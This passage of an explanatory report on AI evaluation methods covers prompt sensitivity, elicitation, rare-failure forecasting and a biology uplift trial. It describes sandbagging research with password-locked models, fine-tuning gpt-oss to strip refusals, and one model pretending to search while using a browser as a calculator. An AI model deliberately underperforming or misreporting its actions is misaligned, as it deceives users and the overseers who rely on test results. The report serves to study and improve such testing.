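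The formulas also assume that items are independent. If a test has 100 questions about 20 passages, and a model gets either all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, the test in effect has only 20 items. At an accuracy of 70 per cent, the margin for generalised accuracy after one run is then 20 points instead of 9. A mixed model can account for such groups, but only if the tester records them. The simple GLMM also assumes that the same items are hard for all the AI models, which may not be true when developers train on different material.

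This precision does not extend to worst cases. If a medical chatbot answers 99 per cent of 10,000 questions correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, whether its 100 mistakes are all trivial or include several fatal doses. Rarer dangers may not appear in the test at all. A GLMM can still estimate the chance of success on items harder than any in the test, but it does so by assuming that the bell curve keeps its shape that far out, and no answers in the data support that assumption.

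## Experiments that change how a model is tested

A margin of error describes how uncertain a score is under one fixed procedure. It doesn't cover how far the score would move if the tester reworded the prompt, gave the model better tools or trained it further. Researchers measure those effects by starting with the same model and changing how they test it.

### Changing the prompt

The 76-point difference that Apollo Research quoted comes from a 2023 experiment by Sclar and colleagues, who varied details such as capital letters, spaces and separators in prompts that included a few worked examples. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that this was the largest difference for one model, LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5 the largest was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between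 examples could shift accuracy by 30 points.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by altering the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. It recorded the worst result for each kind of change. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for two leading models of 2025 and one small open model.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
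|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray characters, the change most like those from 2023, lowered the two leading models' scores by less than 2 points. Typos still lowered every model's score. Even these drops are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers ran each version once and picked the worst of several, and they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They also found that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in 63 per cent of cases. That figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because it includes cases where two nearly tied models swapped places.

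Some of the prompt sensitivity found in older studies came from how the answers were marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions under 12 prompt templates. A common way to mark multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options and ignores what it writes. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When a language model marked Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found, in 140,000 outputs from four models, that differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer at all.

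Individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to a sample of questions, and for 27 per cent of them at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The share was 48 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Those changes mostly cancel out in an average, but they matter to anyone looking for a rare failure.

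The wording of the prompt is now a modest source of error for a strong model on a simple benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored between 74 and 80 per cent on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, which is within the noise for a test of 198 questions. The service that runs the model can matter more. Some companies that host open models cut answers short or return errors, and one developer reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench, the customer-service test, between its own interface and a standard one.

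Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions still has a large effect on measured safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the two formats on the same safety benchmark items and found differences of about 5 to 20 points. Some models looked safer in one format and some in the other, so testers can't correct for the format by adding a fixed number of points.

### Password-locked models

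These experiments show that a score can move, but not how far it is from the best the model could do, because nobody knows the best. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding an ability themselves:

1. They collected good answers to a set of problems, and poor answers from a much weaker model.
2. They trained a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the weaker model.
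3. They tested it with the password, which gave a known ceiling.
4. They tried to bring out the hidden ability without using the password, and compared the result with the ceiling.

If a locked model solves 60 per cent of problems with the password and 10 per cent without it, an elicitation method that raises the score without the password to 55 per cent has recovered nine-tenths of the hidden performance.

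The main experiments used models with about seven billion parameters. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Success depended on what the testers had to train with:

| Available for training | Result |
|---|---|
| Good example answers to tasks with long answers | One example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability |
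| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Recovery took a few hundred examples |
| Example answers from a weaker model | The locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below its ceiling, however many examples it saw |
| No examples, only a way to mark answers | Recovery was good on code and bug explanations if the model started from reasonable answers, and poor on maths, where it started from very bad ones |

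Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because a single letter carries much less information than a written-out solution. Training on scores alone reinforces correct answers that the model already gives occasionally, so a model that never gives one has nothing to learn from. Encouragingly, examples from one subject often unlocked the model's abilities in others, even when each subject had its own password.

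Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on examples from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result for weak examples makes this test less conclusive. The problem will get worse if models surpass human experts, because nobody will then be able to write examples as good as the model's best work.

An ability hidden with a password may also be easier to recover than one hidden for some other reason. In a small experiment with artificial problems, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to make the locks resist elicitation. A method that works on password-locked models could therefore still fail on models outside such experiments, though a method that fails even on password-locked models deserves little trust.

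Recovering a hidden ability is also easier than detecting one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform from harmless ones, although a little training on correct answers restored the hidden performance.

### Scaffolds and computing budgets

Better tools and more time make a large difference to AI agents' performance, and further training does not show what a model could do with either. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and controls what happens after each step. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on a coding benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

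*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a controlled comparison of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on GAIA's general-assistant tasks with three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting. Starace published his predictions in advance, and he expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 points for Opus, the strongest Anthropic model, and 10 for the mid-sized Sonnet. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6.

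Starace's main result is a 28-point gap for Opus, calculated after he removed runs affected by a software fault. The fault mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, so removing those runs is reasonable, but the remaining runs may not be typical. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the others, which may explain some of the gap. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

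Testers also choose how much computation an agent may use before they stop it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. An agent that filled its working memory could replace earlier steps with a summary and continue. It could also submit up to 999 answers. The feedback showed whether each answer was right in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other.

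Larger token budgets greatly improved scores on some tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. Around 8 per cent of the institute's cybersecurity tasks were solved only by agents with at least ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, scores stopped rising within the usual budget. Extra computation seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

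A fixed token budget is a problem for time horizons because longer tasks need more tokens and so are cut off first. For the best recent models on UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80 per cent horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the trend over the past year about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Errors in the human completion times barely affect METR's doubling time, but too small a budget could make progress look slower than it is.

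The joint testing exercise in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) seems to contradict this, because a much larger token budget brought one model almost no improvement on a set of cybersecurity tasks. But the larger budget was five million tokens, and UK AISI's hardest tasks needed at least ten million, so a score that is flat at five million might rise again with a larger budget.

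The right set-up depends on the question. Someone comparing models can give them all the same simple scaffold and budget, but someone looking for the limit of a model's ability should use the best scaffold available and raise the budget until the score levels off. Telling the model whether each answer is right makes sense if real users will also know. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but a patient often can't tell whether medical advice is correct.

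### OpenAI's test of an open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Once people had downloaded it, OpenAI couldn't withdraw it, and anyone with enough skill could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Tests of the released version would therefore have missed much of the risk. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing who couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

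They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the further-trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was generally the best open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight model scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version beat o3. Most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

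According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the further-trained model did not reach the High threshold in either area. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so the comparison errs on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. A more serious problem is that every developer can justify a release by comparing it with the previous one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models could reach dangerous levels even if each one adds only a little.

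METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. METR was satisfied with five of its six most urgent points. For the sixth, METR wanted OpenAI to state clearly what would make a model count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it kept its conclusions.

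### When a lower bound can serve as an upper bound

Stronger elicitation raises the lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that wants to treat the highest score so far as an upper bound must also argue that the people it is worried about have no stronger elicitation method.

OpenAI argued that few attackers could match its training methods. This is persuasive for a small criminal group in 2025, but less so for a government or a rival AI company. METR notes that its review did not cover better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result. Wallace and colleagues also accept that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple.

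The argument also gets weaker over time, because computation becomes cheaper and scaffolds improve while copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can test it again when a better method appears, and add safeguards or withdraw access if necessary. Its argument only has to hold until the next test, whereas OpenAI's has to hold for as long as people can use gpt-oss to do harm.

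Whether a capability counts as available also depends on the crime. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but would risk being noticed while breaking into a live system.

Experiments can support the argument without completing it. If a score has stopped rising as the budget grows, more of the same computation probably won't raise it, although a different scaffold might. If a training method reliably unlocks password-locked models, testers have some reason to trust it when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. The distance to the threshold also matters. A scaffold that adds 14 points doesn't change the conclusion if the best score is 40 points short of a dangerous level,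 but it does if the gap is 5 points. Outsiders can't make that comparison for gpt-oss because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High.

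## Estimating rare failures from small samples

Most tests contain a few hundred or a few thousand queries, while people send language models billions of queries a day. Supporting a claim that a model fails at most once in a million queries takes millions of trials without a failure. To estimate how often such rare failures happen from a small test, researchers have to learn more from each query than whether the answer was good or bad.

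### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Suppose a model refuses two dangerous requests. If the tester kept asking, the model might comply with the first request once in 1,000 tries and with the second once in a billion. A test with one answer per query gives both requests the same mark. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, *p*. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more queries:

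1. The tester measures *p* for every query in the test.
2. The tester converts each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. Riskier queries have higher scores.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For the top score in a test of 1,000 queries, that share is about 1 in 1,000.
4. The tester fits a straight line to the ten points.
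5. The tester extends the line to rarer queries, such as the riskiest in 100,000, and converts the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the points in step 3 lie close to a straight line, which means −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

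In an illustrative test of 1,000 queries, the 1-in-100 query (whose *p* only 1 per cent of queries match or exceed) has a *p* of one in a million, and the 1-in-1,000 query has a *p* of one in 10,000. This tenfold increase in rarity lowers −log *p* by a third. If the line stays straight, −log *p* falls by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Query | −log *p* | Score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
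| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

If a developer's riskiest test query produced a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the developer would therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to produce one about once in 60 tries.

Small errors in the measurements have a large effect on the forecast. Halving *p* for the 1-in-1,000 query would lower the forecast from 1.7 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9 per cent. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

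### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the base version of each. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, not just the ten highest.

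The straight-line forecasts had an average log error of 1.7, which means they were typically wrong by a factor of about 50. The baseline's error was 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline.

An average error of 1.7 is large, and a minority of forecasts caused most of it. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in percentage points.

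The main experiments also defined harm narrowly, as the model writing one particular harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate the probability of that sentence without sampling any answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's *p* would exceed 50 per cent.

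They also tested whether the forecasts could help a red-teamer with a fixed budget find the riskiest query, by choosing between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

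### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test with one answer per query can miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' safeguards. They took the one answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A language model judged which answers were harmful.

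| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but by 1,000 samples per request the order had reversed.

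The second column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. But if the judge makes such mistakes equally often for every model, they can account for at most 17.9 per cent of requests, the share it flagged for Olmo, and most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 per cent would be real.

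### Sampling where failures are common

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating over three million answers per model. Importance sampling reduces that number. The tester draws from a substitute distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result to correct for this. The weight is the result's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the substitute.

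The juggling problem that Kim and colleagues gave to gpt-oss-20b is a harmless example, since most of the model's errors came on versions with the fraction 2/7. Suppose 2 per cent of all versions contain 2/7, and a tester draws a sample of 10,000 in which half do. The tester then weights each version with 2/7 by 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and each of the others by 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. If the model fails on 50 versions with 2/7 and on none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.04 / 10,000, or 0.02 per cent. An ordinary sample of 10,000 would contain only about two failures, too few for a precise estimate.

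In their own experiments, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with ordinary sampling, and they could distinguish between models that were all more than 99.9 per cent accurate. On one problem, the majority vote of 16 answers was wrong 0.025 per cent of the time for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They reported results only where they had found enough failures, and their search for a better sampling distribution makes no progress until it finds at least one failure.

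Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

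Importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate without any warning if the substitute distribution rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the juggling tester had made versions with 2/7 fill 99.9 per cent of the sample, leaving only ten other versions, each with a weight of 980. If the model failed on one in 1,000 of those other versions, its true failure rate would be about 0.12 per cent. But 99 samples in 100 would contain none of these other failures, and the tester would get an estimate of about 0.02 per cent.

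Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They tested a new form of importance sampling on two small models, using events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, such as the appearance of particular words, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Testers have no such reference values for a large model's rarest harmful behaviour, so they can't check for under-coverage in the same way.

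Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could also check how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safeguards. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of the request in general.

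The researchers then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second group was very similar to some in the first. This made the test much easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) argues that deliberately causing many severe failures, as importance sampling does, may itself be dangerous. This is a bigger concern for an agent that can delete files than for a chatbot whose answers nobody acts on. Extrapolation avoids the problem because it needs only near misses.

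### Bounds with a guarantee

A forecast can be too high or too low, whereas a sound bound is a limit that comes with a mathematical proof that the true value doesn't cross it. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that earlier estimates, including those of Jones and Angell, lack this guarantee. Their own method gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt.

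It works because a tester with access to a model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of any given answer. If a search finds three different harmful answers with probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 100 million, the total probability of a harmful answer is at least 6 in 100 million, even if the search missed others.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to about 12 per cent. With the same budget, the new method gave a proven lower limit of about one in a million. That rules out zero, but the upper limit from sampling is still more than 100,000 times higher.

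Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that a lower bound on harm can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their program also calculates an upper bound. It works through a model's possible answers, starting with the most likely, and checks each finished answer against a fixed rule. Suppose the answers found acceptable so far account for 70 per cent of the total probability, and those found unacceptable for 12 per cent. The probability of an unacceptable answer is then between 12 and 30 per cent, because the program hasn't yet checked the remaining 18 per cent.

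Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10 per cent chance of breaking the rule. Of 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the program proved that 54 were risky for the model Qwen3-4B and 142 were safe, leaving 104 undecided. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Proving that the chance of failure is below one in a million would be far harder, because the program would have to find acceptable answers that together account for more than 99.9999 per cent of the probability.

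These guarantees apply only to the prompts that the program checked and the rule it used. If the rule is a list of forbidden words, the rule's bound is on the chance that those words appear. Wadhwa and colleagues can draw conclusions about a wider set of prompts by checking a random sample from it. In one test, they used adversarial prompts that might make models reveal e-mail addresses from a leaked collection. They found with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in that set were risky for each of five models. The statistical uncertainty comes from extending the sample's results to the whole set, since the result for each checked prompt is certain. A forecast can cover queries rarer than any in the sample, but only if its assumptions hold.

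### Whether test queries resemble real ones

The main assumption behind Jones and colleagues' forecasts is that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, but the forecasts can fail even when this is true. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 when checked against another 2,050 prompts. They had split the prompts at random, so a change in what users ask can't explain the error.

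A forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight beyond the test and the test includes the riskiest kinds of query. Suppose one query in 5,000 is in a language for which the model's safety training works badly. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82 per cent chance of containing none, while 100,000 real queries will contain about 20. If the test contains none, the line fits only the other queries and the forecast is too low.

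Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that when the line really is straight, this fitting method usually forecasts slightly too high. Jones and colleagues did see a slight tendency to overestimate. Low forecasts for all eleven models therefore suggest failed assumptions, not just bad luck in the tests. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 on two artificial tasks, but typically by a factor of only about three for one small model on the toxic prompts.

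Changes in what people ask may be a smaller problem in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after GPT-5.4's release by having the model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an earlier OpenAI model. The worst forecast was that GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 replies per 100,000. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the test set-up and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

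This is good evidence that recent conversations resemble those a few months later if the product is similar. It is weaker evidence about new products, because Williams and colleagues warn that new abilities may lead people to use a model in new ways. Their method also can't measure the rarest failures directly. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

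Testers without access to real conversations have to choose a distribution of prompts themselves, and the choice affects the result. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers. The method works in stages. The tester finds a length that only a tenth of answers exceed, generates more prompts like the ones that produced those answers, finds a greater length that only a tenth of the new answers exceed, and repeats the process. After four stages, the tester has reached answers that occur for one prompt in 10,000.

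Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts at random from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model they used for this. They therefore offer the figures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of what users will experience.

### Attackers who adapt

The assumption fails completely when an attacker learns from the model's replies. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the requests were independent of one another and of the target model's replies. After a refusal, an attacker can change the next request and keep the changes that help. Requests adapted this way don't come from the test distribution, so a forecast for a given number of queries doesn't apply to them.

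In the illustrative test above, the riskiest of 100,000 random queries has a *p* of 1.7 per cent. An attacker might find a riskier query in a few dozen attempts. The 25 rewordings that raised Phi-4's probability from one in a million to 19 per cent were not even designed to get round its safeguards.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk therefore estimate the tail of a distribution. The true worst case is the highest probability of failure among all queries an attacker could write, and it may belong to a query that random sampling wouldn't produce in billions of tries. Testers can search for such queries directly, as red-teamers do. But Jones and colleagues note that testers who do this may find failures too rare to matter in practice, and may miss others by searching in the wrong place.

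Testers can still forecast the results of an attack that doesn't adapt. If a program always generates its attacks the same way, 1,000 of them are a fair sample of the next 100,000. The forecast is no longer valid if someone changes the program. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating forecasts with real queries after release, which would help a developer notice when the riskiest queries are getting riskier.

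## Trials with people and observations outside the test

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it doesn't make a test resemble real use. NIST launched a programme of blind tests in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned people not to assume that early scores would predict performance in every real application. To learn whether a result has external validity, researchers need evidence from outside the test. Some run trials in which people use a model for practical work, and others study what models do when they reach real systems, whether by accident or by design.

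### Novices in a biology laboratory

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a biology laboratory. It tested whether language models would help 153 people with almost no laboratory experience carry out the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants practised on a harmless stand-in.

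Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in four-hour sessions, with a list of goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

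The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The success rate for the core tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). AI access could therefore have cut the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, or raised it to about 17 per cent.

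The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take roughly 320 people in each group.

Other results point to a modest benefit. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers added the analysis after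 they knew how few people had finished. The difference in cell growing was statistically significant only among regular attenders, and leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

### Why written tests suggested a larger effect

By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues used scores on such tests to help choose the models for their trial.

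Part of the gap comes from the users. Experts write the questions in these tests, using technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

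On the DNA task, the models also often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, even though one of the tests used to select the models covered that kind of work. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The written tests measured what a model knows, while the trial measured what a beginner achieves with the model's help, so the gap doesn't show that the tests were faulty. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the test scores as an estimate of what a beginner can achieve with the model.

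The trial also does not show that AI adds little to the risk from biological weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were mostly undergraduates, and a determined attacker might have more skill or better tools. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks.

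The models in the trial are also out of date. GPT-5, one of the newest, has a much shorter time horizon on METR's software tasks than the best public models of November 2026. Progress on software tasks is poor evidence about laboratory work, but the trial's figure of 5.2 per cent is also a poor estimate for current models.

### What can go wrong in a trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such studies. It groups them under construct validity, external validity and three other principles: internal validity (whether access to AI caused the difference), statistical conclusion validity (whether the numbers support the claimed effect) and transparency. It also lists dozens of threats to these. The biology trial illustrates several:

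| Threat | How it distorts a trial | In the biology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | People in the comparison group use AI anyway, which hides its effect | Four of 76 admitted occasional use. Excluding them changed no conclusion |
| Model drift | The AI changes partway through, so participants don't all get the same treatment | GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35 |
| Uneven dropout | The people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other | 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the other missed the attendance target. The main analysis kept them in and treated them as not finishing |
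| Knowing one's group | People without AI lose heart, or try harder to prove a point | Participants knew their group, but both groups reported similar effort and frustration |
| Low power | The trial is too small to detect a real effect | Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected |

Participants' expectations pose a greater risk when the participants have a stake in the result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which people reproduced the computations in 20 scientific papers and finished faster with an AI agent. But there were only five participants, all co-authors of the study.

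The guidelines' template for reporting results includes the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For the biology trial, it would read roughly as follows: among novices in the Boston area, eight weeks' access to mid-2025 models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone. The claim "AI doesn't help beginners make viruses" doesn't fit the template because it leaves out most of these details.

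The word "uplift" also needs care because organizations use it differently. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, use it for any improvement in people's performance with AI, while UK AISI ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Meeting this threshold takes more participants, and detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would require about 540 people per group. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

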